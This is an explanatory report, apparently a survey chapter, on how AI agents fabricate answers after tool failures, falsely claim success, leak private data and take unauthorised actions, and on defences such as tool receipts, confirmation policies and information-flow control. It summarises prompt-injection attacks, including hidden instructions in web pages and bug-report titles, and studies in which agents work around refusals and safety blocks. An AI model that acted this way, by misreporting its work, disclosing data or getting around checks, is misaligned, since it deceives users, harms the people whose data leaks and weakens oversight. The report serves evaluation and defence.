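In longer tasks, agents sometimes fabricate even after a clear error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail in each run. The agents ended 17.3% of 2,100 such runs by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed almost as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

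When the system denied access to a file, the agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. When the tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. In 84 of the 307 runs with this second fault, the tool's output was unchanged, so the fabrication rate for results that really were incomplete is probably higher.

This is compatible with the results of Sethi and colleagues, who found little dishonesty when data broke off early, because in their test the data stopped before the requested value, leaving an obvious gap. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent summed them and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Similarly, an order tool might return five of the tenant's ten orders, and the assistant might conclude that the tenant never ordered a desk. If nothing in the result shows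 that rows are missing, such an answer is closer to an honest error than a fabrication.

When a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agents seldom checked it, repeating the call at most once in 91% of runs. When a visible error persisted, agents that retried the same call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Removing the models' written reasoning raised the fabrication rate by 8.3 percentage points.

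Users can also push an assistant into a false report. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 requests, each with a tool result that clearly stated a failure. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the responses still claimed a success that the evidence did not support. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both 2026 models.

The first three models tested almost never made these claims when the request was neutral or urgent, but they did so 85.0% of the time when the user insisted on a choice, as in "Just tell me, has it shipped or not?" The rate was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. The tasks differed between these groups of requests, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

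A general instruction to be open about failures cut the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action cut it to 0.8%. Like the status line, this format gives the model a place to record a failure. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, since a reply that admits the problem can still suggest a next step. Zhu and colleagues tested no tasks in which the tool worked, so they could not tell whether the format also leads models to doubt real successes. The scorers could recognise the format, which may have influenced them.

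### Claimed success at the end of a task

AI customer-service agents sometimes claim success after failing a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 published test runs by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, a simulated customer asks for a change to a flight, an order or a phone service, and a program then checks the database. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. In 616 of these failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the closing message claimed that the agent had done what the customer wanted.

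The share of failures that ended in such a false claim was 45% for airlines, 47% for shops and 3% for phone services. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the service. Advani suggests that this discourages false claims, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Models that reason before answering were not reliably better. One of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures.

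A second language model is poor at detecting false claims of success. Even the best judge Advani tried rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one at most 65% of the time. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A much simpler program, trained on the words in each run, reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. It learns the phrasing typical of one set of tests, so a company would probably have to retrain it for its own product.

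### Newer models

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic make fewer false reports in their developers' tests than earlier ones. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a task that normally requires a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to disclose this in 1.6% of cases, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a nearly fiftyfold improvement, whereas an earlier version of the test, reported in the main text of the system card, showed a tenfold one.

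OpenAI's coding deception test counts misleading final reports on programming tasks. These include false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, checked its work or still has something running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's. On an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol.

The company chose coding tasks that tempt models to mislead, and ran both tests without the instructions against deception used in its products. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often users receive false reports. OpenAI has since repeated both tests for its always-on agents.

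Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the models' June system card, the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reviewed 886 sessions in which its staff had used Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, for real work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another summary of the card, describes recurring problems in those sessions, such as skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts, but it gives no rate for them.

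Progress has been uneven. Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions in system prompts to state falsehoods. That test did not involve failed tools, but a company's system prompt could similarly pressure an assistant to tell customers that nothing went wrong.

### Checking a report against the record

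The harness can keep a log of what the agent did and what came back. If the assistant tells the tenant "I've cancelled your order" and the log contains no cancellation call, software can stop the message. Matching free text to log entries is difficult, however. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number that appeared in no tool result. When the agent did the same tasks without the monitor, it answered wrongly in only 24% of the cases where the monitor withheld an answer. The monitor had wrongly flagged such things as list numbering and parts of dates.

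Kaynar and colleagues built a more careful check, which looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. If something does not match, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. Combined with a second model that monitors the agent after an error, the check cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version, which only used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46).

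Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes giving the model a signed receipt for each call. It works in four steps:

1. The harness runs the tool and records its name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as a date or price. It adds a *hash* of the input and another of the output, which are short codes that change if the data changes.
2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one.
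3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number. In its answer, it labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, an outside source or an unsupported statement, and cites the receipt for it.
4. Software looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

If the assistant says that the desk shipped on Monday and cites a receipt that does not exist, the software can flag the claim immediately. If the receipt exists but shows Thursday, the software can catch the error by comparing the claim with the receipt. A plain log would work as well if only the harness can write to it. The signature is useful when the record passes through other software that might alter it.

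Basu tested the design on 1,800 artificial responses in four languages, after inserting an error into two thirds of them. The software caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught 82.3% of inferences presented as tool results, but detecting these depends partly on the model labelling its own claims accurately. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the average across the six types of error, which were equally common, is 87%. Errors that models make on their own may be subtler than inserted ones.

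Even a perfect match between claim and receipt leaves some questions open, as the tenant's order illustrates.

| Claim | What software can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked up your order" | That the lookup ran, and with which number | Whether the number belongs to the tenant's order |
| "It hasn't shipped" | That the lookup returned this status | Whether the shop's data is correct and complete |
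| "I've cancelled it" | That the cancellation call ran and reported success | Whether the shop actually stopped the order |
| "You should get a refund by Friday" | That the facts behind the estimate came from a tool | Whether the conclusion follows from them |

An invented order number would therefore produce a valid receipt for the wrong order. To catch the error, software would have to compare the number in the call with what the tenant wrote or with an earlier search result. The $32,000 total would also pass, because it matches the rows the tool returned. For the cancellation, the assistant could look up the order again afterwards and report the status it finds.

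Receipts also require control over the harness. If the assistant hands the task to an agent that another company runs, it may receive only that agent's final report. Basu then falls back on fetching the cited pages again, repeating any calculations and comparing important facts with independent sources. This takes longer, and it caught 78.4% of the invented sources in the test.

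## Actions and disclosures beyond what the user authorised

A receipt can show that an agent sent an email, but not that the user wanted it sent or would have approved of its contents. An agent can act without permission, and can also disclose private information while doing exactly the task the user set.

### Private data, outside content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three features that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then use that content to tell the agent what to fetch and where to send it. An email account provides all three features, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. An agent can also leak data in less obvious ways, by including it in the web address of an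 image it loads or a link it gives the user to click.

Suppose the tenant has asked the assistant for a letter to the landlord about the late rent, and a stranger emails the assistant a hidden instruction to forward the tenant's bank statements. The table shows how each risk changes when a developer removes one of the three features.

| Feature removed | Theft by the stranger | Careless disclosure to the landlord |
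|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Blocked, because the instruction never reaches the model | Still possible, because the model can add the diagnosis without any prompting |
| Outgoing channel | Blocked, because the statements cannot leave | Still possible if the tenant copies the draft into an email without noticing the diagnosis |
| Stored private data | Blocked, because there is nothing to steal | Still possible for anything the tenant mentions in the request itself, as in the Secret Santa demonstration |

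Removing any of the three features makes the assistant less useful. Without outside content, for example, it cannot read the landlord's emails. The removal also has to be complete, since a stranger's text may already be in memory from an earlier conversation. Willison advises people who combine tools from different suppliers to avoid having all three features together, because no single supplier can protect the combination.

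### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Assistants can carelessly disclose private information even when no one is attacking them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, built the 493 scenarios on which Goel and colleagues later tested their fine-tuned models. Each scenario starts from a privacy norm taken from US regulations, research on vulnerable groups or a survey of online workers, and described by the five parameters of contextual integrity. GPT-4 then expanded each norm into a short story and a record of an agent searching through calendars, emails and notes. In one scenario, John asks for help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a job.

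The researchers removed the last step of each record, in which the agent sends the message. They asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and separately had it write the missing message. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly but leaked the information in 26.4% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly but leaked the information in 38.3%. With an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-4's leakage rate fell only to 24.5%, while Llama-3-70B's rose from 36.5% to 39.2%.

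The gap may look larger than it is, because the correct answer to every question was "no". A model that objected to everything would have scored 100% without understanding any norm. Asking the question also draws attention to privacy, whereas requesting an email does not. The scenarios were meant to provoke leaks, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Even so, the results show that a developer cannot infer how an assistant will behave from its answers about privacy.

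Later work suggests that training can narrow the gap. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2025) reports that training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure, and that the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

Another approach is to make the privacy question a step in the task. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, did this for online forms, such as an application for a bank account or a registration for a work event. They gave an assistant 51 types of information about an invented person, and human annotators judged which fields it should fill in. Two measures describe the result for a form:

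Utility = fields filled in correctly / fields that the assistant should fill in

Leakage = fields filled in wrongly or rightly that should be blank / fields that should be blank

Suppose a rental application has fields for the tenant's name, address, employer, salary, medical conditions and religion, and the last two should stay blank. If the assistant gets the employer wrong and fills in a medical condition, its utility is 3/4 and its leakage is 1/2. An invented medical condition would also count as a leak, because leakage doesn't depend on whether the value is true.

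The researchers compared four designs:

- One model fills in the form and leaves blank whatever it considers inappropriate.
- A supervising model first decides, field by field, what the assistant should share. The model that fills in the form never sees the fields that the supervisor rejects.
- The supervisor also explains each decision before making it.
- The supervisor first writes an "information flow card" that describes the disclosure in the terms of contextual integrity, and then decides.

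The design with the card did best on both privacy and utility. Forms suit this approach because each field holds one fact, which software can withhold without affecting the others. An email has no such fields, and a single sentence may contain both what the recipient needs and what they should not know.

### Usefulness and leakage at work

Workplace documents mix facts that the recipient of a message needs with facts they should not receive. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 office tasks in which an agent gathers material and sends a message to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. In each task, the agent's searches return four facts of each kind, scattered through emails, chats and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.2 generated the material and judged the messages, and its judgments agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

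| Model | Necessary facts conveyed | Sensitive facts disclosed | Tasks with any disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 96.2% | 14.6% | 31.1% |
| Grok-3 | 95.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 13.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 87.7% | 22.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 8.4% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.1% | 6.1% | 15.8% |

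More useful messages, meaning those that conveyed a larger share of the necessary facts, also tended to disclose a larger share of the sensitive ones. The correlation was 0.40, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 conveyed almost the same amount of necessary information, but Grok-3 disclosed more than twice as many sensitive facts. None of the nine models combined high usefulness with few leaks.

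Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more and leaked more, whereas in CIMemories larger models leaked less. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models overlook sensitive details in long documents and so cannot repeat them. CIMemories presented short facts in a list, which even a small model can read in full.

Users can unintentionally lead an agent to disclose more sensitive information. GPT-5 leaked more often when the instruction stressed thoroughness. When the user also listed places to look, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled, and the messages contained less of what the recipient needed. A prompt telling the agent to withhold sensitive information reduced that share from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of necessary facts conveyed from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking the model to reason about the roles of sender and recipient reduced disclosures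 by a similar amount, to 22.1%, and preserved slightly more of the necessary facts (84.9%).

### One reply, nineteen readers

An assistant in a group chat has to judge whether each private fact it knows is appropriate to share with each reader. If it speaks for one member of a team of 20 and knows five private facts about that person, it has 19 × 5 = 95 such judgements to make, and sharing a fact with even one reader who shouldn't see it is a leak. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) contains 562 workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one member. The assistant has notes about its user, who might have a chronic illness and want to avoid extra work. The chat ends with a colleague's question, such as whether the user can take on another task. A good reply declines the task without mentioning the illness.

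Each chat had two versions. In one, only the colleague who asked would see the reply, and in the other the whole group would. In both, the model was told who should not learn the private information. GPT-5.5 leaked that information in 14.2% of the private replies and 26.7% of the group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Four of five smaller open models also leaked more often in group replies. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked in more than 60% of replies in both versions.

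Without the note about who should not know, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of group replies. Because the user had stated no preferences, this version of the test counted any disclosure of a private fact as a leak. A moderately strict privacy prompt, taken from CIMemories, halved the rate to 24.5% and only lowered the share of useful replies from 82.0% to 80.4%. The strictest prompt reduced leaks to 9.3%, but useful replies fell to 65.8%. The moderate prompt barely helped the small models.

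To find the cause of the leaks, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats: who was present, who already knew the fact, and whether a particular person or the whole group should learn it. The small Llama models often lost track of who was present. The strongest models mostly got that right, but many of their leaks either came from misjudging what was appropriate for the group or occurred even though the model had answered every question correctly. PrivacyLens found this second pattern in older models in 2024.

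Users can't tell from a completed task whether such a leak has occurred. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps in a pilot with the agent OpenClaw. In 67 of those failures, the agent had completed the task. In one leak, the agent told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

### When another agent asks

The recipients in these tests did not press for more, but a company's agent might, for instance when it sells insurance or rents out flats. In *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), assistants planned trips, home purchases and insurance for 12 invented users by talking to a service provider's agent. That agent helped with the task but also carried out one of 864 attacks. In 611 of them it asked for private details, and in 253 it tried to get the assistant to do something the user did not want, such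 as buy a more expensive option or cancel an appointment.

The requests came with plausible reasons and usually appeared after two or three turns of real progress. In one attack, an estate agent's system asks who visits the user and how often, to find the right guest room. The assistant should answer that the user needs space for visiting family, without mentioning that the partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. In another, the agent suggests cancelling a fertility consultation to reduce stress during the house hunt.

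The table gives the results for travel planning. The last column shows how much of the plan the assistant completed in the privacy tests.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Other attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
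| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of its plans as GPT-5 but rarely took an unwanted action, so a capable planner is not necessarily easy to manipulate. It still disclosed private details in more than half the privacy attacks, probably because planning requires some disclosure and it is hard to choose how much detail to give. For insurance, it leaked in 94% of attacks on information that was useful in a less precise form, compared with 58% for information unrelated to insurance.

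Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text may not help much either, because the provider's agent is a legitimate participant and the assistant should answer many of its questions. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider first whether each disclosure was necessary reduced successful privacy attacks from 67.2% to 43.5%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The rates for unwanted actions may also be somewhat too high. Most of those attacks were attempts to sell a more expensive option, and they counted as successful if the final plan included it, even though the assistant might sometimes have chosen it anyway.

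### Incidents in products

Attacks have also worked on products in use. In June 2025, Willison listed recent attacks by researchers on Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's official MCP server, which connects models to the code-sharing site GitHub. The GitHub server had all three dangerous features. It could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open a user's private code, and publish that code in a proposed change to a public project. The researchers' attacks demonstrated weaknesses and are not evidence of actual thefts. Willison writes that companies promptly fixed the flaws behind almost all the attacks of this type he had collected since 2023, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

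Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity, which Willison also describes. A web page offering a guide for programmers contained instructions in type one pixel high. The instructions led Gemini to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

A 2026 case had more serious consequences. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, an entry in a wiki that draws on Willison's account, describes an attack on the programming tool Cline. Someone wrote instructions in the title of a bug report, and a bot that used AI to sort the reports followed them. The attack led to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline's software and the release of a malicious package, which could harm people who had never used the bot.

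In July, the security company Manifold showed that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The assistant started one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical when the user had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which the assistant reads the data silently. The software around the model accepted a forged click as the user's consent, so an attacker did not need to deceive the model, and training the model would not fix the flaw.

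### Stopping to ask

A *confirmation policy* specifies when an agent should stop and get the user's approval, for example before it buys something or sends certain messages. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused an outcome the user had not authorised. The policy is on by default in OpenAI's products.

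| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
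| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some rates for single outcomes are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI tested each outcome on different tasks. The company made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates are not estimates of how often users would encounter these problems.

Moving from Sol to Astra without the policy cut unauthorised outcomes by more than four fifths, while adding the policy to Sol cut them by a little over half. The policy worked best for transactions, where the moment to stop is obvious. For Astra, it did not reduce the rate of improper disclosure, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference small enough that it may be chance. The policy probably did not help because an agent can only ask about a disclosure that it recognises as one, and it will not ask about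 including the diagnosis if it treats that as a normal part of the letter.

Asking for approval of every message would catch more, if the user reads each one. The tenant would have to notice one sentence about depression in a letter they had asked for. The approval also has to cover the action the agent takes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an action. Separate software holds the passwords and carries out only an action that matches the description. Zhou and Zhang also point out that circumstances can change before a message is sent. If the tenant withdraws the approval or the landlord's address changes, the old approval should no longer count.

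An agent can also try to get around a refusal. In another OpenAI test, when software denied the agent access or warned it off, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra did in 19%. In a related test, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests without the other safeguards in its products, and most situations in the first were low-stakes.

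### Letting software decide what may leave

A confirmation policy of this kind is still text that the model may misapply. A stricter approach uses software outside the model to track where each value came from and apply a fixed policy on which tools may receive it. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is an influential example. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates the order of the agent's steps from the data that passes through them. Each value carries a record of its source and who may receive it, according to *SPA* (2026).

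For the tenant's request to send the landlord a payslip and a proposal to pay late, such a system might work as follows:

1. It turns the request into a plan before the model reads any outside text. The plan is to look up the landlord's address, fetch the payslip, read the landlord's last email, write the letter and send it.
2. It labels every value. The address comes from the tenant's contacts. The tenant and the landlord may see the payslip, but only the tenant may see the bank statements. The email is outside content.
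3. Anything the model writes inherits the limits of the values it used. If a paragraph draws on both the payslip and the statements, only the tenant may see it.
4. Before the message goes out, the software checks that the address came from the tenant or the contacts, and that the landlord may see everything the letter draws on. If either check fails, it blocks the message or asks the tenant.

An instruction that a stranger has hidden in the email can affect the wording of the letter but cannot add a step to the plan. It also cannot supply a new address, because the address would be marked as coming from the wrong source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes the same point about web pages, which may be safe to summarise but unsafe as the source of an email's recipient.

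The protection depends on the policies, which people have to write for each tool. If nobody has specified who may see the diagnosis, the software has no basis for keeping it out of the letter. Some legitimate tasks also need to use outside content in a sensitive action, such as making a payment to the account number in the landlord's letter about the deposit. A strict policy blocks this payment, while a lax one would also allow a payment to a fraudster who sent a convincing letter.

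Some rules also depend on meaning, such as whether a sentence reveals an illness. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a related technique for databases in which a rule can call a language model to decide this. Only the model's answer is subject to its errors, and the checks on where the data may go remain fixed.

Fixed policies can also prevent an agent from finishing its work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two such policies using a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a test of agents under injection attack. One policy was based on the source of each value. The other came from FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which labels information by how trustworthy and confidential it is. The study also compared both with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

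| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Policy based on sources | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The attacks had almost no effect on how much work the agent completed under either policy, but both policies made it complete many fewer tasks even without an attack. One of the FIDES rules allows an important action only if everything that led to it is trusted. This rule would often block an agent that has just read a stranger's email, which probably explains much of the lower completion rate. A stronger model than GPT-4o might find more ways to finish tasks within the rules.

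### Planning each disclosure

PrivacyFlow, which Staab and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses the careless disclosures that fixed policies tend to miss. Before the agent acts, copies of the model go through the request in stages. They rate how sensitive the information is and list each piece of data in the plan with its source, purpose and recipients. They then work out what each recipient could infer and check the plan against the norms of the setting. The last stage approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also send the plan back to be revised, preferably by leaving a fact out and otherwise by making it less precise or masking it.

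The inference stage tests for leaks that a filter would miss. In the pilot, for example, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review.

The researchers tested the design on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with emails, calendars and notes that change between tasks. Their test, PrivacyBench, is unrelated to the test of the same name by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. A sequence counts as leak-free only if none of its tasks leaks. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary agent's figure to PrivacyFlow's.

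| Model | Leak-free sequences | Average task score | Leak-free with every task fully done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 84.6% → 75.9% | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 97.0% → 94.2% | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 96.4% → 90.9% | 32.9% → 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 92.2% → 76.6% | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 89.2% → 78.0% | 7.7% → 15.4% |
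| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 90.2% → 71.6% | 9.5% → 12.4% |

The starting figures are low largely because each sequence contains six tasks, and a leak in any one of them counts against the whole sequence. The ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash agent avoided a leak in 89.5% of single tasks. If leaks were independent, about 51% of sequences would be leak-free (0.895⁶), close to the 52.9% observed. A plain instruction to protect privacy, tested on three of the models, changed the single-task rate by at most 3.2 percentage points.

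PrivacyFlow made every model leak less, but GPT-5.4 completed fewer sequences in full without a leak when using it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow caused 240 new task failures, and 201 of them brought no privacy benefit because the model did not leak on those tasks with or without PrivacyFlow. Most of these failures were incomplete actions, such as a message without an essential detail, so better planning might recover many of the tasks without more leaks. PrivacyFlow also took 3.9 times as long with this model and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

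Unlike CaMeL, PrivacyFlow does not enforce its decisions in software. The planner can misjudge what a recipient should know, and the copy of the model that carries out the plan can depart from it. Staab and colleagues allowed such departures because a rigid plan can fail when something unexpected happens. In a sample of 200 remaining privacy failures, 90% began in the first two stages, when the model rated the information and drew up the plan. Enforcing the approved plan more strictly would have prevented few of those. Gemini 3 Flash judged the test results, and models from the same family had generated the scenarios.

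PrivacyFlow can also ask the user when it is unsure. It did so in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. If disclosures that the user approved are not counted as leaks, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leaks and an average task score of at least half rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the user in these tests was another language model, which accepted most plans with little objection. A real user who was asked a question in roughly nine of every ten tasks might start approving requests without reading them, and a tenant could then formally consent to sending a diagnosis to their landlord without realising it.

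## What a test of an added capability can show

Staab and colleagues ran each model on the same tasks with and without PrivacyFlow, so the drop in leaks came from PrivacyFlow rather than from easier tasks. A developer who adds memory, retrieval or tools to an assistant needs the same kind of comparison, which works only if nothing else changes. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, compared two assistants that differed in both model and memory system, and it cautions against attributing the difference in their results to memory alone.

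### The same assistant with and without memory

An assistant with memory may behave worse over time for reasons other than its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent with memory 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised commitments, increased over the months. But they also increased for an agent without memory, because Enron was heading for collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

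To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of the agent's memory after different numbers of interactions. They tested the agent on the same requests with each copy, without letting the requests change the copy, and also with no memory at all. They attributed a violation to memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched a retrieved entry. The last condition matters because a model's answers vary between runs, so one of two identical agents will sometimes fail by chance when the other doesn't.

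Agents with memory consistently did worse than agents without it, and the rate of violations caused by memory rose as the memory filled up, even though nobody was attacking them. In one case, a memory system had merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent told a third employee to expect £20,000. The main set contained only requests that had caused a failure in a pilot, which inflated the rates. A random sample of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

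Testing on frozen copies doesn't show how one mistake leads to another. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), both the memory and the state of the user's applications carry over from session to session, and nobody repairs earlier errors. If the assistant deletes a calendar entry in the second session, the entry is still missing in the fifth. This is closer to what a user would experience, but it makes the cause of a late failure harder to find. A developer can combine the two methods by letting the assistant run continuously and saving copies of its memory along the way.

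The comparison should also use the harness the company will release. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. Two harnesses made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. On questions about sycophancy, this harness made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. It had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the copies' inputs, which changed the question they were answering.

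Harnesses can also change which model looks best, just as they changed Gurram's fabrication rates. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different harnesses. Consistency ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would mean full consistency. The paper recommends using several harnesses to evaluate a model. A developer evaluating a product can treat the model and its harness as one system.

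### A test for an email assistant

Suppose a company wants to add memory to the tenant's email assistant. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write histories of 30 sessions for each of 20 invented users. The histories include secrets, tentative plans and facts that later change. Half of them also contain an email from a stranger with a false claim about the user's wishes.
2. Run the assistant through each history in the release harness, once with memory on and once with it off.
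3. Pause after 0, 10, 20 and 30 sessions and make the same 40 email requests five times each, without saving anything from them. Some emails need a remembered fact, some should contain none, and some need one fact but not a closely related one, such as the salary but not the bank balance.
4. In the runs without memory, let a simulated user type in whatever the email needs, as a real user would.

This produces 16,000 emails with memory and 16,000 without. All the emails for one user draw on the same history, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The company should therefore calculate the difference for each user first and base its margin of error on the 20 users.

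| Measure | What it counts | What the runs without memory show |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Necessary facts that reach the recipient | How well the assistant does when the user supplies them |
| Effort | Words the user types and questions the user answers | How much work memory saves |
| Improper disclosure | Emails containing a fact the recipient should not get | Leaks that come from the inbox or the request |
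| Total disclosure | Share of the user's private facts that ever leak | The same, over the whole period |
| False memories | Emails that state an outdated or invented fact about the user | Errors that the model makes anyway |
| Planted claim | Histories in which the assistant saves the claim, and those in which it later acts on it | Whether the assistant obeys the email without storing it |
| False reports | Claims to have sent an email that the mail log contradicts | Whether memory affects honesty about actions |

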